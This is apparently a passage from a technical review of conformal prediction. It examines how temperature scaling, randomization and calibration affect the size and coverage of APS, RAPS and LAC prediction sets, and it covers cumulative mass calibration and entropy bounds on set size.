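| None | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| Label smoothing | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 |
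| Mixup | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Both mixup and label smoothing change the trained network itself, so calibration may not be the only reason their sets are much larger. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered a network's calibration error from 3.69% to 2.24% and enlarged its APS sets from 9.06 to 12.1 labels. With LAC, temperature scaling slightly enlarged the sets of one CIFAR-100 network (from 2.23 to 2.34 labels) and slightly shrank those of two others.

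Making predictions more extreme had the opposite effect. For the VGG16 network on ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from about 20 labels to 5. Xi and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the temperature that brings the scores of the true labels as close as possible to the threshold. For one vision transformer, this gave a temperature of 0.52 and reduced the average set from 14.6 labels to 2.3. At temperatures below about 0.2, however, the computer rounds small probabilities to zero, and the sets grow again.

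### Why the cumulative sets grow

A temperature above 1 lowers the total probability of the top labels for every input, including the held-out examples that determine the threshold. The prediction sets grow if the totals for new inputs fall further than the threshold does. Dabah and Tirer argue that this usually happens, because the threshold comes from a difficult example with spread-out probabilities, while a typical input has one dominant label, so its total can fall further.

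An example with four labels shows the effect. To keep it simple, the scores are not randomized, and the method adds labels until their total reaches the threshold. The same difficult held-out example, whose true label ranks third, sets the threshold at both temperatures:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult example | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16) |
| Threshold (total of its top three) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
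| Typical input | (0.92, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01) | (0.67, 0.14, 0.12, 0.07) |
| Labels needed to reach the threshold | 1 | 3 |

The threshold falls by 0.06, but the typical input's top probability falls by 0.25. The mathematical results support this explanation but don't fully prove it. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold always falls as the temperature rises above 1, but their result on the gap between typical and difficult inputs covers only small changes in the probabilities.

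LAC avoids the problem because it does not sum the probabilities of the labels ranked above a given label. Like any threshold set, its prediction set depends only on how labels are ordered across inputs.

### What the larger sets buy

More even coverage can require larger sets, so larger sets after calibration don't necessarily mean that calibration is harmful. Suppose half the photographs are clear and the other half are equally likely to show any of five species. The smallest sets that cover 90% on average have one label for each clear photograph and four for each ambiguous one. They average 2.5 labels and cover 100% of the clear photographs and 80% of the ambiguous ones. Covering 90% of each kind takes an average of 0.9 labels for the clear photographs and 4.5 for the ambiguous ones, or 2.7 overall.

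The class gaps in Dabah and Tirer's table fit this explanation, since temperature scaling narrowed the APS gap in all six cases. It also narrowed the RAPS gap in all six, but the LAC gap showed no consistent trend and was usually wider than the other two (23.1 points for ResNet152 on ImageNet).

Some of each gap is due to chance. Even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the most extreme 5% of classes would be off by about 11 points on ImageNet, where only about 40 images per class were left for testing, and by about 8 points on CIFAR-100, where about 80 were left. The APS gaps after scaling, 9.0 and 7.8 points, are close to these values, so little of the avoidable unevenness between classes remained.

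The two studies show that a lower calibration error is no reason to expect smaller sets, but they don't show that correct probabilities would give large ones. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable parameter and can easily leave the improbable labels with too much probability, which enlarges cumulative sets for no benefit. Expected calibration error would not reveal this because it depends only on the top label.

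Dabah and Tirer recommend fitting two temperatures, one for the probabilities that users see and another for the label sets. The second is chosen for the preferred balance between set size and even coverage. Someone who wants only small sets can more simply use LAC, whose sets averaged 1.92 labels on ImageNet, compared with 11.1 for APS. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may not make coverage more even.

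Later experiments mostly agree. In medical image classifiers, *LATA* (2026) found that as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.4, LAC sets barely changed while APS and RAPS sets grew. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) also found that more extreme probabilities shrank APS and RAPS sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) tried five temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and chose 0.1, which gave the smallest APS sets, with 89.7% coverage.

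### Without randomization, the result can reverse

*Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports a different pattern, using an APS score with no random term. On CIFAR-100, the sets first grew as the temperature rose and then shrank. On Cora-ML, which has far fewer classes, they only shrank. During one training run on CIFAR-100, the average entropy fell from 6.3 to 1.1 bits while the average set grew from 17.3 to 58.6 labels. The paper also proves an upper limit on the average set size. Once entropy is high enough, this limit falls as entropy rises, but it includes an unspecified multiple of the number of classes, so it gives little information about actual sizes.

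Randomization probably explains the difference. Suppose a classifier is usually right and very confident, with a top probability of 0.99 for one photograph and 0.9999 for another. Without randomization, most scores are just below 1, and the 90% threshold may be about 0.9999. The first photograph then needs several more labels to reach the threshold. With randomization, the score of the top label is spread evenly between 0 and its probability, so the threshold falls to about 0.90 and one label is usually enough.

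In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. TabPFN is a model pretrained on artificial tables. It receives labelled examples together with new inputs and predicts the new inputs' labels without further training. The researchers applied TabPFN to numerical features that existing networks extract from images, text and sound, and compared it with standard classifiers trained on the same features. The main comparison had ten classes and 100 labelled examples per class.

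They also checked calibration beyond the top label. Top-5 calibration error compares the total probability of the five most probable labels with how often the true label is among them. TabPFN had the lowest error of four classifiers for every list length from one to five, yet its ordinary APS sets were three times as large as those of k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar labelled examples:

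| Classifier | Top-5 calibration error | APS size without randomization | Coverage | APS size with randomization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.005 | 5.51 | 99.8% | 1.39 | 91.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.013 | 6.03 | 99.6% | 1.39 | 90.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.029 | 5.31 | 99.6% | 1.65 | 90.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.038 | 1.69 | 95.5% | 1.50 | 89.8% |

A coverage of 99.8% does not contradict the upper limit given earlier, which is 90.2% for the 500 held-out examples here, because their version without randomization keeps adding labels until the total reaches the threshold. It therefore includes a last label whose own score is usually above the threshold, which raises coverage well beyond the target.

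k-nearest neighbours had small sets for a poor reason. It looked at only five neighbours, and when they all agreed, it gave their label a probability of 1. One label then reached any threshold, whether or not it was right. With randomization, TabPFN tied for the smallest sets. Set sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the actual coverage is also similar.

### Cumulative mass calibration

The studies above use calibrated probabilities to build conformal sets. Kazantsev and colleagues instead use conformal sets to correct the probabilities. They call a classifier cumulative mass calibrated if, for every target coverage rate, its cumulative-mass sets contain the true label at least that often.

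The true probabilities always meet this condition, but so do many underconfident predictions, because their sets cover more than the target. The definition therefore detects overconfidence much better than underconfidence.

They propose two measures of error that count deviations in both directions. One is the difference between actual and target coverage at a single target. It can be positive even for perfect probabilities, because the last label added often takes the total past the target. With true probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a target of 80%, the set has two labels and covers 90%. The other measure avoids this by comparing coverage with the sets' total probability instead of a target. For each input, it forms the top-1 list, the top-2 list and so on up to all K labels. It then sorts these lists into bins by total probability and averages the gaps between coverage and total probability.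 With 1,000 classes, most of the lists are so long that their coverage and total probability are both close to 1, which can make the average gap look small.

Their correction method gives each input its own temperature:

1. Use conformal prediction to find the label set for the input at the chosen target.
2. Find the temperature at which the labels in this set have a total probability equal to the target. The total falls as the temperature rises, so a simple search is enough.
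3. Report the probabilities at that temperature.

In the worked example at the start of this section, the 80% set for the blurred photograph contained the gazelle and the impala, with a total probability of 0.90. A temperature of about 2 changes the prediction to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), which lowers that total to 0.80. The cumulative-mass set of the corrected prediction is then the same as the conformal set, so it has the same guarantee of average coverage.

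But the method treats an average as if it applied to each input. For this photograph, the original total of 0.90 was already right, so the corrected total of 0.80 is too low. The correction would be exact if the sets had the right coverage for each input at every target. For example, if the set containing only the gazelle had 50% coverage and the set containing the gazelle and the impala had 90%, the impala's probability would have to be 40%. Nobody can guarantee such sets, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. On image datasets, especially those with many classes, the method lowered both new measures and the usual confidence and classwise calibration errors compared with existing methods.

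### Entropy and the size of conformal sets

Set size and entropy both measure uncertainty. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli et al., 2024) proves a link between set size and H(Y | X), the average entropy of the true class probabilities, not the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities.

Let C be the conformal set and |C| the number of labels in it. As in the proof of Fano's inequality, the uncertainty splits into two stages, here whether C contains the label and then which label it is. If C contains the label, the remaining uncertainty is at most log |C|, and if not, at most log(K − |C|). For a target error rate α below 0.5, this gives

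H(Y | X) ≤ h(α) + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × E[log |C|] + α × E[log(K − |C|)]

where h(α) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities α and 1 − α. The first average is over inputs whose set contains the true label, and the second is over the rest. A looser version needs only the logarithm of the average set size.

Dabah and Tirer tested a ResNet152 with 1,000 classes, 5,000 held-out images and a coverage target of 90%. After temperature scaling, the LAC sets averaged 1.92 labels, so the looser version of the bound limits the average true entropy to 2.45 bits, out of a possible 9.97. The APS sets averaged 11.1 labels, which gives a limit of 4.73 bits. Both limits are valid for the same images, so the larger sets are not evidence of higher true entropy. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) favours small sets because they give a tighter limit at the same coverage.

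If the sets depend only on the prediction, the proof also works for someone who sees the prediction but not the image. The average entropy of a fully calibrated classifier's predictions must therefore be below the same limit. If this network's predictions had an average entropy of 3 bits, the network would have to be miscalibrated.

The formula also gives a minimum average set size for a given entropy. With 1,000 classes and an average true entropy of 5 bits, conformal sets with 90% coverage would need at least 14 labels on average, whichever score produced them. Below about 1.6 bits of entropy, the looser version of the formula gives no useful minimum.

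Changing the temperature changes the reported entropy but not the true entropy. New information about the input can lower the true entropy, and Correia and colleagues tested whether this shrinks the prediction sets. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups, and the researchers told the classifier which group each image belonged to. With a coverage target of 99%, the average LAC set fell from 19.7 labels to 10.3, and the average APS set from 26.0 to 15.7. When they gave the group for only 30% of the images, the LAC average was 15.7.
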